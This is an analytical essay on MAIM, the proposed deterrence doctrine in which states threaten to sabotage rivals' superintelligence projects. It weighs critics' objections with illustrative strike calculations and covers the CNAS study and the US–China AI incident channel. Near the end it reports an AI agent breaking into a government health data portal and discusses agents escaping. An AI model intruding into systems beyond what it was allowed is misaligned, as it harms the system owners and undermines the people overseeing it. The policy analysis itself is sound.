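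The three authors rank the ways a worried state could interfere, from mildest to most severe. The state would first spy on the project, as intelligence agencies already do. It could then secretly sabotage the project by having an insider or a hacker spoil the training, so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center or its power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles or bombs. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. The authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because a project is easy to disrupt in other ways.

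The threat is supposed to keep the peace because a government that expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance has less reason to spend billions on one and more reason to negotiate. To avoid an accidental war, proponents want states to tell each other which activities would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from one that runs chatbots. Inspectors might eventually check what each side's computers are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal form of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification.

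MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the prediction as saying that great powers will use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, because they will fear for their survival. The prediction could be right even if the threats made nobody safer, because states that threaten each other sometimes end up fighting.

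### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by firing first. A leader who receives an alarming report can wait for more reliable information, because the weapons needed for retaliation would survive an attack.

MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has done any harm. Waiting is dangerous because a completed superintelligence might make later sabotage impossible. A rival's progress is also harder to detect than missiles in flight, which radar and satellites can track. A government has to infer from scattered clues that a laboratory is close to a breakthrough.

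Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the comparison with MAD. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation and attribution would both be less reliable under MAIM than under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who carries it out.

That answers the objection about the threat in general, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Such a warning works only if the rival knows that somebody sent it. If a hacker spoils a training run so subtly that the engineers blame themselves, the rival loses time but doesn't learn that it crossed a line. A state would have to make the sabotage recognizable or deliver the warning some other way, such as through its diplomats.

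### When an attack would pay

A simple calculation shows what the theory depends on. Suppose a state attacks whenever

s × p × L > C

Here s is the chance that the strike works, p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise be decisive, L is the attacking state's loss if the project is decisive, and C is its loss from attacking, including any retaliation. All the numbers are invented. If p = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 8, a strike that is certain to work prevents an expected loss of 10 and causes a loss of 8, so the state attacks. If the strike has only an even chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 5, so the state does not attack.

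Rearranging the formula gives the lowest p at which an attack pays, which is C ÷ (s × L). With L = 100, the results are:

| Chance that the strike works | C = 4 | C = 8 | C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 25% | 16% | 32% | 64% |

The state has to estimate p, and a mistake can start a war. Suppose C is 8, the strike is certain to work and the true value of p is 0.04, but analysts put it at 0.1. The state attacks, taking a loss of 8 to avoid an expected loss of 4. If p is really 0.2 but analysts put it at 0.05, the state does nothing and faces an expected loss of 20, when striking would have limited its loss to 8.

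Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an agency reviews a harmless project every three months, and each review has a 10% chance of putting p above the 8% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. This assumes the errors are independent. The same analysts would probably repeat their mistakes, which would make a false alarm less likely overall but harder to correct.

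Better spying cannot remove all the uncertainty, because p is the product of two probabilities. If a project has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 20% chance of giving its owner lasting dominance, p is 10%. A spy inside the laboratory could improve the first estimate but not the second. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of competition between the United States and China, argues that even a successful AGI project would not automatically bring dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and it might fail.

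Another reason Wildeford and Delaney doubt a decisive lead is that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could widen the gap very quickly, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about it. Their argument is a reason to take a small p seriously, but it also makes mistaken attacks easier to justify. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might set L at 1,000 instead of 100. With C at 8, a strike certain to work would then be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.8%, and few intelligence agencies could confidently rule out a risk that small.

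### Observing a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that states would misjudge each other. In his hypothetical example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

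Chips and data centers are visible but may be poor measures of progress, which also depends on algorithms that satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. The release surprised senior American officials as well as investors.

Arnold also doubts that spies could keep up with a rival's progress. A breakthrough might be over before they understood what was happening, and at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. China's companies are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. A state also has good reason to mislead foreign spies about its progress if it expects them to recommend sabotage. A spy sent to check how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the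 secrets needed to build it, so the rival may treat observation as theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that the race for superintelligence causes this danger with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even without a theory of deterrence, and that MAIM would at least give them a reason to talk, set limits and allow inspections.

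They have a good point about where the fear comes from, but they also expect and welcome international norms that are more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects. If other governments condemned such attacks less, C would fall. In the table, halving C from 8 to 4 also halves the p at which an attack becomes worthwhile, so more harmless projects would become targets. Inspections would reduce that number by improving the estimates of p. The danger is that tolerance for sabotage may grow before reliable inspections exist. Hendrycks and Khoja call early work on verification promising, while Arnold objects to basing deterrence on tools that nobody has built yet.

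Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs has the same logic, but that logic applies less well to sabotage of rival AI projects. In a nuclear war, firing first may destroy missiles that would otherwise hit you. Bombing a rival's AI data center leaves its missiles and most of its hackers intact, so it does not prevent an attack on your own data centers and probably provokes one. The spiral would be more plausible if the rival's AI systems were its best weapon.

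### Where the line lies

Even a state with excellent information needs to know what would provoke an attack. Several critics say MAIM cannot work because it has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague, and propose drawing the line at the point where many AI systems develop the next generation entirely on their own.

This line would be less clear in practice. Suppose AI systems design and run every experiment at a laboratory, and four engineers approve the results each morning. The research is not fully autonomous, although the engineers may approve almost everything they see. A government could keep the engineers there just to stay on the permitted side of the line, and its rivals would have to find out whether the engineers ever rejected any results.

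David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. They add that if those projections are wrong, states could enforce an earlier line with the same inspections. An earlier line would leave more time to respond but cover more ordinary research, and governments would be less willing to accept it.

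Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this vague threshold to legal terms such as "reasonable", which influence behaviour without an exact definition.

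The power grid is weak evidence, because a rival gains little by causing a blackout in peacetime. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into infrastructure networks and seemed to be preparing for a future conflict. The vague threat may have discouraged an attack, but it did not stop the preparations. A state racing for superintelligence would gain much more by testing a vague limit, and could approach it in small steps. Courts also clarify over time what a vague legal standard such as "reasonable" means, but no court does this between the United States and China.

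### Whether sabotage would deter a rival or only delay it

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state has little reason to give in to the threat. It would lose about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as it would if a rival sabotaged it, and if it continues, it might keep the project.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a project to build it costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average and giving up is worth 0, so the state continues. The threat of losing the project would deter it only if sabotage worked more than 95% of the time. MAD avoids this problem because an attacker risks losing its cities, not just the benefits of the attack.

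A penalty beyond the lost project would change the result. If sabotage also reduced the state's payoff by 10, for example because the state lost power stations it needed for other purposes, continuing would be worth −4 on average. But imposing such a penalty requires further escalation, which carries a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. The state would have to protect the project with money it could otherwise spend on research. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. And if it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could plan accordingly.

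That last claim is too confident, because a state that protects its data centers and keeps inspectors out may be planning to dominate the world or may only be afraid of sabotage. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, and a public policy of sabotage would give even a peaceful state a reason to guard its data centers and refuse inspection.

Critics also say that sabotage only postpones the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja would partly agree, since they hope MAIM will delay dangerous projects for some years until states can agree on something more stable. Judging by Yandex's losses, destroying scarce chips could provide some of that delay.

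The value of a delay depends on what the states do with it. If they have a 40% chance of reaching an agreement in time, and the rival otherwise resumes and finishes its project, even a strike that is certain to cause the delay solves the problem only 40% of the time. With p = 0.1 and L = 100, the strike prevents an expected loss of 4, well below a cost of 8. It might also spoil the talks meant to produce the agreement.

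### Hardening and dispersal

A state could try to protect its project against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that give off too much heat to go underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable links. Even so, the United Arab Emirates was considering building partly underground after Iran's attacks.

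Peace under MAIM requires both sides' AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. The theory's proponents therefore advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a serious escalation. A government would find this advice hard to accept, because the same protection keeps out criminals and terrorists who want to steal the model.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that rivals would achieve less by attacking it and have less reason to try. They draw inspiration from changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missiles on submarines are the obvious comparison, because neither side could destroy the other's nuclear forces once many of them were hidden at sea.

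The calculation supports both sides to some extent. If s falls from 1 to 0.5, the state in the example no longer attacks, so resilience can prevent a strike. But a state that sees its rival building protection may attack before the protection is finished. If a strike has a 90% chance of working this year, it prevents an expected loss of 9 at a cost of 8. If the chance will fall to 50% next year, this is the last year in which attacking is worthwhile. It is therefore safer to build resilience early, while p is too low for anyone to consider attacking.

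Dispersing a project over many sites makes it harder to stop, but also harder for inspectors to check, so the state loses a way to show that its work is harmless.

### The risk of war between nuclear powers

The most serious objection is that an attack on China's or America's AI industry could lead to nuclear war. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and could itself count as an act of war. Sabotage would then be self-defense that preserves a balance of power.

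International law currently gives little support to sabotaging a rival's AI project. The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a computer program that might one day help invent weapons is far from an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. They may be right, but a state considering sabotage now has to plan for how others would react under current norms.

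The risk of nuclear war also makes C almost impossible to estimate. Suppose the ordinary losses from a strike come to 3, and the losses from a nuclear war would be 1,000. If the strike has a 0.5% chance of causing a nuclear war, C is 3 + 5, or 8, and the state in the original example attacks. If the chance is 1%, C is 13 and the attack is not worthwhile. Nobody can tell these two chances apart, so the state's decision would depend on a guess.

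Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before they wrote, and no long war had followed by then. By March 2026, however, the United States and Israel were fighting a much larger war with Iran. The earlier strikes may not have caused that war, but Iran is not an encouraging example. The comparison is also weaker for China, which has nuclear weapons, as Iran did not.

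### What the CNAS study recommends

Some American analysts want the government to work through such an attack in advance. The CNAS study, dated August 27, 2026, assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It examines what the United States and China might do while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to succeed, when only one has it, and when both do. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, has worked in the White House.

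Press accounts differ on what he wants. The study recommends that the government hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends tracking progress toward AGI, setting up diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Its list of recommendations does not include an attack, although the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as his advice.

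The study does discuss attacks as options for a state that has fallen behind. In passages quoted by TechRadar, Stokes says the state could sabotage its rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he also writes that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed, whereas states already tolerate some cyberattacks as normal behaviour short of war.

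Some evidence supports the distinction. Around 2010, a computer program called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and Iran did not go to war over it. But China is far stronger than Iran was. If its leaders believed that an AI project would decide the country's future, they might not care whether a bomb or a program did the damage.

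At an online event about the study, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The assessment would be sensible if it showed officials how weak their evidence was likely to be, but China could see it as the first step toward a strike. The study warns that AGI may not arrive at one recognizable moment, which would make it hard for either government to judge when to act.

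The published Chinese response was hostile. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion article in a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, calls the study "highly inflammatory" and compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It notes that both countries have nuclear weapons and warns that people who move between think tanks and government could make such ideas official policy. It adds that any country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids could become targets once somebody calls them a strategic threat.

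The article shows how a threat that its supporters consider defensive can look to the country it is aimed at. It describes an attack on civilians and does not treat an American strike as possible self-defense. However, the article is not a statement of government policy, and the newspaper often uses strong language about the United States. Chinese officials may take a calmer view in private.

### The US–China incident channel

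The American and Chinese governments later agreed on a more modest way to reduce the danger. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced on September 25, 2026 that the two governments would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI". Xi had said the day before the announcement that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

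The channel is still unfinished. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when it would start work or which incidents would justify using it. On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents.

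Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. After the Hugging Face breach, Australia said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American company's agent did the same in China, officials there could easily mistake it for espionage or the start of a sabotage campaign. A quick message from Washington explaining that nobody had ordered the intrusion might stop them from retaliating.

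Both governments would first have to learn of the incident themselves. Triolo says they need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for informing the other country. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would set a 15-day deadline for reporting, which is much too long for a crisis in which data centers are failing.

Other experts interviewed by VOA suggest narrower uses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

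The Robot Insurgency players wished they had such a channel, but a channel alone would not make either side believe the other. A government whose agent had escaped would say that the intrusion was an accident, and so would a government that had ordered it. The message would be more convincing if it came with logs, the agent's instructions and a way to shut it down, but these could reveal how a company's best models work. Officials who already know each other may also find it easier to judge a message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

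The channel would help much less with the misjudgment that worries MAIM's critics, because it covers incidents rather than research progress. Neither government has promised to say how close its companies are to superintelligence. Under MAIM, a state that admitted it was close would invite sabotage, and one that said it was far behind would gain little, because its rival would expect it to say so whether or not it was true.
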